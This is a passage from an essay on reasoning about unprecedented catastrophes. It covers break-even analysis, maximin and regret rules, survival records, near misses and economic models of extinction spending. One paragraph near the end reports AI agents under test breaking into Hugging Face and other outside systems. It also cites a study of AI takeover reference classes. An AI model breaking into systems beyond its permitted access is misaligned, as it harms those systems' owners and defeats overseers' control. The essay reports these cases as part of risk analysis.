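Suppose the measure lasts ten years and would cut the risk of extinction over that decade by a tenth. It breaks even if the risk without it is 0.09% over the decade. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, the risk is about 1% over the decade, and the measure is worth about $10,000 a person. At Ng's ceiling of 0.01% a year, it is worth about $1,000, which is just enough to justify it. The two economists could therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of ten and both approve the measure. If the only danger were natural, with a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, the measure would be worth less than $12 a person and both should reject it.

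Break-even analysis works well here because people can disagree widely about the risk and the decision may still be the same. It also requires people to estimate the effect of the measure, which a probability of catastrophe doesn't include. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that this effect is easier to define for asteroids, because analysts can compare deflecting the asteroid with doing nothing. For AI, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

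The calculation counts only deaths among people alive today. Anyone who also values future generations should accept a smaller reduction in risk for the same money. But the measure leaves less money for everything else, and Martin and Pindyck showed that several measures may not be worth adopting together even if each would be worth adopting alone.

The method fails when the range of plausible risks is wide and includes the break-even point. If the risk over the decade could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, the measure is worth between $10 and $100,000 a person, and officials can't decide whether to adopt it just by knowing that it breaks even at 0.09%. Sunstein gives a more extreme example, a technology with $900 million in benefits and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms to which nobody can assign probabilities. Officials can sometimes wait for better information, but waiting also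 has drawbacks, and decisive evidence about an extinction risk may come too late.

### Avoiding the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. B looks sensible if you know nothing about the odds, but you might well prefer A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

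The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when people have no reliable probabilities, when they care very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner argued that climate change met these conditions. Sunstein disagrees that the gains matter so little, because cutting emissions as fast as maximin would require could raise energy prices and increase poverty.

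Sunstein had proposed a related rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. His reasons were that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of preventing catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. He also based the rule on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

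In the 2024 paper, Sunstein recommends maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar and the precautions don't cost too much. Officials can sometimes judge whether these conditions hold without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a loss of $10 million, and a ban would bring neither. Maximin favours the ban, but most people would accept a possible loss of $10 million for a possible gain 200 times as large.

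Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people have probabilities, which they don't under pure uncertainty. A more practical objection is that a society might face 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and 20 lesser but still serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it might spend everything on the first possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the dangers that will probably happen.

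Maximin also gives no guidance when every option could end in extinction. Suppose a country can allow research on dangerous viruses or ban it. If it allows the research, a virus could escape and kill everyone, but if it bans the research, a natural virus could kill everyone because nobody has developed the vaccine. Both policies have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A stricter rule against any policy that might end in extinction would forbid both. Sunstein made this objection to strong precautionary rules in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), calling them paralysing because inaction carries risks too.

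Under maximin, making extinction less likely also has no value unless it becomes impossible. Cutting the chance from 20% to 1% leaves the worst outcome as bad as before. A milder version avoids this by comparing worst-case probabilities instead of worst outcomes, but it works only if somebody can defend the probability intervals. If the chance of extinction is between 1% and 20% without a treaty and between 0.5% and 10% with one, the treaty is better by this rule.

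### Plans that do acceptably in many models

Robust decision making means looking for a plan that does acceptably in all or most of a set of models, rather than the best plan for one of them. A common version uses regret, the difference between how well a plan does in a model and how well the best plan for that model would have done. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but that the two agree only in special cases.

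Suppose a moderate safety plan costs $200 a person and removes 60% of a risk, while a strict plan costs $900 and removes 90%. The table shows each plan's cost plus the value of the remaining risk of death, again valuing a life at $10 million. In the last scenario, the strict plan creates a danger where there was none.

| Scenario | No plan | Moderate plan | Strict plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | $0 | $200 | $900 |
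| 0.05% risk of death | $5,000 | $2,200 | $1,400 |
| 0.5% risk of death | $50,000 | $20,200 | $5,900 |
| Strict plan creates a 0.5% risk | $0 | $200 | $50,900 |

If only the first two scenarios are considered, maximin selects the strict plan because its largest loss is $1,400. Minimax regret selects the moderate plan because its largest regret is $800, the difference between its $2,200 cost and the $1,400 the strict plan would have cost. The strict plan's largest regret is $900, which occurs when there was no danger and the spending was unnecessary.

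The next table shows how the largest regret changes as analysts admit more scenarios.

| Scenarios admitted | No plan | Moderate plan | Strict plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk and 0.05% risk | $3,600 | $800 | $900 | Moderate |
| The same, plus 0.5% risk | $44,100 | $14,300 | $900 | Strict |
| All four | $44,100 | $14,300 | $50,900 | Moderate |

The choice changes twice, although nobody has said how likely any scenario is. A supporter of the strict plan can argue for including the worst danger, and an opponent can argue for including the possibility that precautions backfire. Any scenario that is included can determine the choice, however unlikely it is, and leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

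Climate researchers have applied these methods to real models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used robust decision making with 100 differently structured models of the climate and the economy. Minimizing regret led to faster emissions cuts than averaging the models, because cutting too little could cause much more regret than cutting too much. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, finds that maximin is often too conservative and concludes that no method gives policymakers a unique answer.

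These modellers at least know roughly what to vary, such as how much damage each degree of warming does. For some other dangers, people may not be able to list the scenarios at all. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is true of advanced AI, whereas people testing a new medicine often know what could go wrong and where to look. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory requires people to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so it can't deal with a state that nobody has thought of.

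Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work across a range of estimates of AI risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In the example above, this rules out both safety plans, because each costs money when there is no danger. A reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and expect them to increase existential risk. That expectation is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Sunstein would accept some unnecessary precautions in the hardest cases, where catastrophe is possible and waiting is unwise.

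They should find it easier to agree on measures with ordinary benefits. Suppose the moderate plan includes monitoring for new diseases, which also catches enough ordinary flu to save $250 a person. The plan is then better than no plan in all four scenarios, whatever their probabilities. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that people should reject an option if another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. But they would still have to decide whether to adopt the strict plan instead, which would be better in two of the scenarios and worse in the other two.

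## What a record without catastrophe can tell us

Someone who declines to name a probability of catastrophe can still rule some probabilities out. Ng, for example, ruled out Stern's rate by pointing to how long *Homo sapiens* has lasted. A longer record of survival rules out more, but it is evidence only about dangers that existed during that period.

### Estimating a rate from no events

Suppose a danger has existed for T years without causing a catastrophe. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of such a record is e^(−λT), which is about 5% when λ is 3/T. A higher rate would make the record even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. This is called the rule of three. By the same rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can put the risk of death per operation below about 1%.

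The rule gives a ceiling rather than a best guess, and the 95% is not a credence that the true rate lies below that ceiling. To get a credence or a best guess, a forecaster needs a prior, which is a spread of credence over the possible rates before looking at the record. Laplace's rule, used in the sail example, starts with equal credence in every rate from 0 to 100%. After n years without the event, it puts the chance of the event in the next year at 1/(n + 2). The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which puts more credence near 0 and 100%. With that prior, the chance is 0.5/(n + 1). Both rules are exchangeable models of the kind that supporters of an uncertain rate use.

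| Record | Length | Ceiling (rule of three) | Next year (Laplace) | Next year (Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human extinction | 200,000 years | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| No nuclear war between armed rivals | 77 years | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The nuclear record starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became a nuclear-armed rival to the United States. The starting date matters a great deal because the record is so short. Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organization, counted one nuclear war in the 74 years since the weapons were developed, or about 1.4% a year. It put little weight on this figure, mainly because the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945. Starting in 1949 excludes that war and leaves no nuclear wars in the data.

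Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are only weak evidence about the risk. For the next 77 years, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war, the Jeffreys prior gives 29%, and a constant rate at the ceiling of 3.9% a year gives 95%. The ceiling for *extinction* by nuclear war is also 3.9% a year, because the record contains no extinctions either. Nearly everyone would put the risk of extinction far below the risk of war, but they can't base that difference on the number of years without either event.

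For a technology that nobody has built yet, n is zero. The rule of three then gives no upper bound, while Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both give a 50% chance of catastrophe on the first trial. The figure is 50% whether the technology is a fusion reactor or an engineered virus, and whether a trial means a year or a century. A forecaster who starts with a Beta(1, 99) distribution instead gets 1%, because with no trials the estimate depends only on the prior.

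### The natural background

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival to estimate how high the extinction risk from all natural causes combined could be. This estimate includes dangers scientists haven't discovered, since humanity has survived those too, whereas adding up the risks from known dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would miss them.

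They calculated how likely humanity's survival record would be at each possible extinction rate, and compared this with its likelihood at a very low rate of 1 in 100 million a year. They were modestly confident in ruling out rates that made the record ten times less likely, and nearly certain in ruling out rates that made it a million times less likely.

| Start of the record | Length | Yearly ceiling, modest confidence | Yearly ceiling, near certainty |
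|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the most optimistic of these figures, 1 in 870,000. It rests on the assumption that *Homo sapiens* has the same extinction rate as the earlier species in its genus.

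The calculation uses a constant rate, but if the rate varied, the same ceiling applies to its average over the period. It also assumes that natural dangers are no worse for people today than for their ancestors. Today's population is larger and spread over more of the Earth, which is a reason to think these dangers are less of a threat now.

Other evidence fits these ceilings. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Supervolcanoes seem harder to reconcile with the ceilings, because one estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years. If every such eruption killed everyone, people would almost certainly not be here. But the largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000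 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

The ceilings don't apply to dangers people have created. Nuclear-armed rivals have existed for less than 0.04% of the 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction since 1949 had been 1% a year, humanity would have had a 46% chance of surviving until now, so its survival would be no great surprise. The average risk over the 200,000 years would have risen by only about 1 in 260,000 a year, well within the ceiling.

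Some dangers are partly natural. Air travel can spread a new disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack. The ceilings still help in judging claims about such dangers. If natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions must have made them at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the most optimistic ceiling.

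Survival as a species is also weaker evidence about existential catastrophes other than extinction. Hunter-gatherers who lived through an eruption did not depend on power grids or global food trade. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, so the rule of three puts the rate of its permanent collapse below 0.03% a year. Even this bound assumes that ancient Mesopotamia was as fragile as the modern world economy.

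### Could survivors have seen anything else?

People can only study a past that their ancestors survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring about the deadliest events. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in five of the 50 that do. Only five of the 55 inhabited worlds, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past, which understates the true chance by a factor of 5.5.

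The factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They pointed out that nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that had struck within the last million years. The Moon's craters are a separate record of impacts, but scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

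Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how far this worry could raise their ceilings. They added a step that early humans had to pass before they could study their own past, such as developing language or science. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. In a world with a high extinction rate, people survive to pass the step only if they do so unusually early, so the past they look back on is shorter than humanity's.

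The record becomes worthless only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years, with almost no chance of coming sooner. They found that implausible because some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that no correction is necessary. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't have had different evidence. Suppose Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally she learns nothing from this about small fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones. Similarly, the fact that people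 are around to study the past is evidence about how dangerous it was.

To see how the effects combine, suppose that humanity has lived through 11 periods, that it has a 10% chance of surviving any given eruption, and that the geological record shows exactly one eruption. We can then compare a dangerous world, where each period has a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption, with a calmer one, where the chance is 1 in 11.

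| | Dangerous world | Calmer world |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Survival and exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among worlds with survivors, a single eruption is more typical of dangerous worlds than of calm ones, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues described. But people in dangerous worlds rarely survive, and with both facts taken into account, the evidence favours the calmer world by about 72 to 1. A geologist who ignored survival and only counted eruptions would get exactly the same ratio, because humanity's chance of surviving one eruption is 10% in both worlds.

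Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. Jill could have seen the Earth die, so she would take its long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts should agree with her.

A critic could object that the comparison depends on how Jill came to be watching the Earth. If she had searched the galaxy for any planet with living people on it, she would have found one even if nearly all such planets were deadly. Thomas compares this to a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The argument also depends on how people should reason when an event affects how many people ever exist, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this.

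The dispute makes little difference to the upper limits on the risk of natural extinction. If Thomas is right, the original limits hold, and if not, they probably rise by less than a factor of two. The dispute matters even less for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them.

Observer selection has more effect on estimates of cosmic disasters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date the Earth formed, rather than its survival, to limit how often events that would destroy whole regions of space could happen. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. By Thomas's account, their method shows with 95% confidence that these events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas would instead apply the equivalent of the rule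 of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

### Counting smaller catastrophes

When no catastrophe of a given size has occurred, researchers can count smaller ones. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is about a 2% chance per year. Events that kill 10% have about a 0.2% chance per year, or a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

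In this range, the frequency of a catastrophe is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people it kills. Steinhardt doesn't extend this relationship to 100%, but doing so would give an extinction rate of 0.02% a year. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 1 in 200 million billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. Either the world since 1500 has been far more dangerous than before, or the relationship stops holding somewhere below 100%. It also doesn't hold for smaller catastrophes, since events that kill 0.1% of people have happened 0.08 times a year, less than half as often as it predicts.

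Steinhardt also suspects that the lists are missing older disasters, because the recorded rate appears to rise in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines. The period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. Steinhardt thinks that better food production and storage have probably made famines permanently rarer, but that the decline in major wars may owe more to American dominance, which might not last. Whether the five-century average is too high for the coming decades therefore depends on a judgement about international politics.

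Steinhardt uses the list differently for new technologies. Nobody has invented a technology that directly caused a catastrophe of this size, so novelty alone isn't much reason for alarm. But most of the past catastrophes came from either organisms that copied themselves, such as the plague bacterium, or coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. Engineered pathogens can copy themselves, and AI systems could both copy themselves and coordinate to seek power. This is a sensible way to choose which technologies to examine, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe for any of them.

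### From small events to large ones

Most dangers don't allow the kind of extrapolation that astronomers use for asteroids, because the data run out long before the sizes that matter.

Suppose biological attacks that kill at least 100 people happen once a decade. If doubling the number of deaths makes an attack half as frequent, one that kills 8 billion people should happen about once every 800 million years. If doubling the deaths makes it only 29% less frequent, it should happen about once every 90,000 years. A few dozen small attacks might not be enough to tell which rate of decline is right, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000.

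Even a well-measured slope might not hold for the largest catastrophes. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. A virus that spreads through cities might never reach a remote island, so extinction could be much rarer than a straight line suggests. But an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would try to reach the island, and small attacks by people with ordinary political aims are poor evidence of what such an attacker would do.

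Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) had no historical record of biological attacks on this scale, so in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* they used an expert survey, earlier risk assessments and simple models. They asked readers to treat the results as initial guesses.

### Inventions instead of years

When a danger comes from inventing something, it may be more natural to measure the risk per invention than per year. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* separates the two rates when collecting reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. The choice greatly changes the amount of evidence available. Nuclear weapons, for example, provide 77 years of experience with armed rivals but count as only one invention.

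One of the reference classes consists of past inventions that might have seemed threatening when they were new. None has caused human extinction, and Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior to estimate a 0.6% to 6.3% chance that the next one will. The formula gives about 0.6% after 80 inventions without an extinction and about 6% after seven, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts inventions individually or in broad categories. The count also treats each invention as a finished trial, although nuclear weapons, for example, could still cause extinction.

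Other reference classes give very different answers. If superhuman AI is like a newly arrived species that is much more capable than its neighbours, the relevant figure is the share of other species that such newcomers drive extinct. Freitas-Groff's estimates of this share average 6.7% and go as high as 67%. If AI is like other proposed causes of extinction, such as supernovae and bioterrorism, the highest estimate is 0.056%. Overall, the estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control is higher, from 5% to 60%, and Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the two ranges.

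This is the reference class problem again, and Freitas-Groff offers the figures only as a starting point. They make arguments easier to follow, because somebody who thinks the risk is above 10% is probably relying on the comparison with species and can then defend it.

### Near misses

In 1961, an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs completed three of its four arming steps as it fell, and according to a declassified report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe. The year before, the rising moon had caused an early warning system to report a Soviet missile attack with "99.9% certainty". Rethink Priorities cites a list of 18 such close calls. It also cites an estimate based on incidents like these, which puts the median chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year,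 with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (Alfano, 2026) shows why the interval is so wide. The hazard rate is the frequency of close calls multiplied by the chance that a close call escalates to nuclear war. Historians can count close calls, though secrecy hides some of them. Alfano lists seven between 1950 and 1991, or about one every six years, and one since. If each had a 1% chance of escalating, the Cold War rate would be 0.17% a year. At 10%, it would be 1.7%. Alfano's own estimates for countries that keep their weapons on high alert range from about 0.1% to 2% a year, and Alfano acknowledges that they depend much more on the assumed chances of escalation than on the data.

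The eight incidents provide a little evidence about escalation, since none of them ended in nuclear war. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, they rule out only escalation chances above 31% per incident. Laplace's rule gives a ninth incident a 10% chance of escalating, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 5.6%.

Finding more close calls in the archives only slightly raises the estimated rate of catastrophe. Eight in 77 years, each with Laplace's 1 in 10 chance of escalation, give a rate of 1.0% a year. With 18, the chance for each falls to 1 in 20 and the rate is 1.2%. With 100, the rate is 1.3%, the same as Laplace's rule gives from counting only the years without a catastrophe. Every additional close call is evidence that danger arises more often and also that people are better at containing it. Rethink Priorities notes that some people look at the list of close calls and conclude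 that the world has been lucky, while others conclude that it is hard for an accident to become a war.

To learn more from near misses, researchers have to judge how close each one came to catastrophe. Engineers could test how often a switch like the one at Goldsboro fails, but it is much harder to say how often an officer would have believed the false alarm. Many of the alarms ended because operators looked for other signs of an attack and found none, which Rethink Priorities takes as weak evidence that the checks work. During a crisis, though, officers who already expect an attack might read the same signals differently, and nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to find out. People also often repair the faults that a close call reveals, so even a long list of close calls isn't a set of repeated trials. And even if the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, it might not have started a war, and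 a nuclear war might not end humanity.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Nobody can measure how often such break-ins would lead to catastrophe. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from earlier AI incidents to one that kills 8 billion people, but called the fit tenuous and poor.

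## What economic models can and cannot say about an unprecedented catastrophe

Economists can calculate how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe using somebody else's estimate of its probability. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, derives its key number, an annual "peril rate" (the extra mortality risk during a dangerous period), from forecasters' estimates of the chance of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The model can estimate the returns to science if these forecasts are right, but it can't show that they are right.

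Other economic models of extinction have the same limit. They can show how much to spend at a given level of risk, or whether a policy would raise or lower that risk. They can also show which assumptions affect the answer most, and sometimes the probability of catastrophe isn't the most important one.

### How much to spend on a one-time risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk as a one-off event rather than a yearly rate. In the model, AI either kills everyone at the end of a period of about ten years or never does. Jones sets the risk at 1% if people spend nothing on safety. This is lower than the median answers in a large survey of AI researchers, which were 5% or 10% depending on the question.

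US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but people could spread the cost over many years. If the danger is up to 20 years away, Jones suggests spending about 5% of GDP a year could be reasonable. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

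The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. As in break-even analysis, the right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones compares the benefit of the last dollar spent on safety with the benefit of consuming it. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = ε × p × V.

Here p is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. ε measures how effectively safety spending reduces that risk. If ε is 0.01, spending 1% more on safety cuts a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Even with such a weak effect, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

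In the full model, ε changes with the amount spent. Jones's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The table shows how the best level of spending depends on the risk. Jones gives the first four results, and the last comes from applying the same formula to a risk of 10%.

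| Extinction risk with no spending | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |

With the other baseline numbers unchanged, people in the model should spend nothing on reducing the risk if it is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. The model can therefore support either no spending or a huge programme, depending on which expert's probability estimate is used.

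The best level of spending also depends on assumptions about how well spending works. If people can remove at most 20% of the risk, it falls from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP. If they can remove up to half of the risk, but spending a year's GDP would achieve only 20% of that reduction, it falls to 7.2%. If a year's GDP would achieve 80% of the possible reduction, it falls to 12.5%, because people need to spend less to reduce the risk.

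Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random between 0 and 2% and varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. It was above zero but below 1% of GDP in 1.8% of the runs, and at least 1% in the other 65.1%.

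These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't probabilities that spending is justified in the real world. When Jones let the risk go up to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

In this model, somebody who is uncertain about the risk should spend what is best at the average risk, rather than the average of the runs. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, with everything else at the baseline. The best spending would be nothing in the safe case and 23.2% in the dangerous one, which averages 11.6%. But people have to choose a budget before they know which case they are in, and their expected welfare depends only on the average risk. That is 1%, so they should spend 15.8%.

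None of these results gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, Jones's baseline rises to 29.5% of GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The model supports this for anyone who puts the risk at around 1% and thinks spending would work reasonably well.

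### What people pay to avoid extinction

Jones treats extinction as exactly as bad as the sum of the deaths it would cause. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tested that valuation against US spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier puts the chance that an asteroid devastates the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, halving the risk saves an average of about 4,080 lives in a population of 340 million. The work cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

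Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, in which case Jones's figures are too high. But voters may also find it hard to judge such small probabilities, and countries may hope that somebody else will pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. If these two problems explain the low spending, Jones's figures could be right and governments could be spending too little. Chevalier expects both problems to be worse for AI, because its risks are harder to estimate and countries have strong economic reasons to keep developing it.

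It is also unclear what spending on AI safety would buy. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari contrasts this with the pandemic, when the costs and deaths were well defined. Many proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it, whereas Jones's model treats safety as a separate purchase. If a government required a year of testing before each release, for example, much of the cost would come from delaying the benefits.

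Lashkari also suggests that planners who can't settle on one probability prepare for the highest one they consider plausible, so only the upper end of their range affects how much they should spend. In Jones's model, they should spend about 40% of GDP if they think the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and 15.8% if they lower the top of the range to 1%.

### The dismal theorem

Jones's model limits how bad a catastrophe can be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) presents a "dismal theorem" that shows that without such a limit, the expected loss from a disaster can be infinite if people have only limited evidence about how bad it might get.

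Suppose we want to know the value today of guaranteeing people one extra unit of consumption in 200 years. The poorer they are by then, the more it will help them. If η is 2, the extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. To find its expected value, we multiply its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level, and add up the results.

If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the sum is finite, because each further halving of consumption eventually becomes so much less likely than the last that it adds almost nothing. But people have to estimate the width from limited observations, which can't rule out a much wider curve. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme outcomes are rare but much more likely than on a bell curve.

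For example, suppose the chance that consumption halves k times is proportional to 1/k^11. At first, each further halving adds less to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption than the one before. But nine halvings are 73% less likely than eight and make the extra unit four times as valuable, so the ninth adds about a tenth more than the eighth. After that, each halving adds more than the last, and the sum grows without limit. More data makes the tail thinner, but the sum still grows without limit. If the chance is proportional to 1/k^22, the contributions start rising after the 16th halving instead of the eighth.

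After eight halvings, people would be consuming 1/256 of what they consume today, and after 16, 1/65,536. They would have died long before that. Weitzman therefore caps the loss with a figure for the value of civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life. The sum is then finite, but it depends heavily on that figure and on the probabilities of the worst outcomes. Weitzman argues that these can matter more than the discount rate, which Stern and Nordhaus had disagreed about.

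Weitzman applied this to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of greenhouse gases from their pre-industrial level. Drawing on 22 studies and allowing for further gases released by the warming itself, he put the chance of more than 10°C at about 5% and of more than 20°C at about 1%. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" and considered the uncertainty a reason to take them more seriously, because knowing less about the possible warming gives its probability distribution fatter tails.

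Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the theorem with a town near an earthquake fault. To be safe from the worst earthquake in a typical century, the town might ban building within 100 metres of the fault. Planning for rarer earthquakes would usually change this distance very little. If the theorem applied, the distance would rise to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 as the town planned for still rarer ones, and no distance would be large enough.

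Nordhaus thought that an infinite expected cost requires very strong assumptions. One is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000, which nobody would do. This is a good objection, though Weitzman avoids it by limiting the loss.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. Suppose the largest asteroids are impossible to deflect. Their expected damage, however large, is the same whatever people do, so it shouldn't affect how much people spend on deflecting smaller ones. A decision should depend on how much each policy would change the probability of the worst outcomes.

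Nordhaus also disputed the climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies, which gives a small study the same weight as a large one. In Nordhaus's example, one study has ten observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their 95th percentiles gives about 0.36, but pooling their data gives about 0.02. He also used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Any such limit makes the expected cost finite in his version of the model. But Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature wouldn't help much, because nobody knows how much damage such extreme warming would do.

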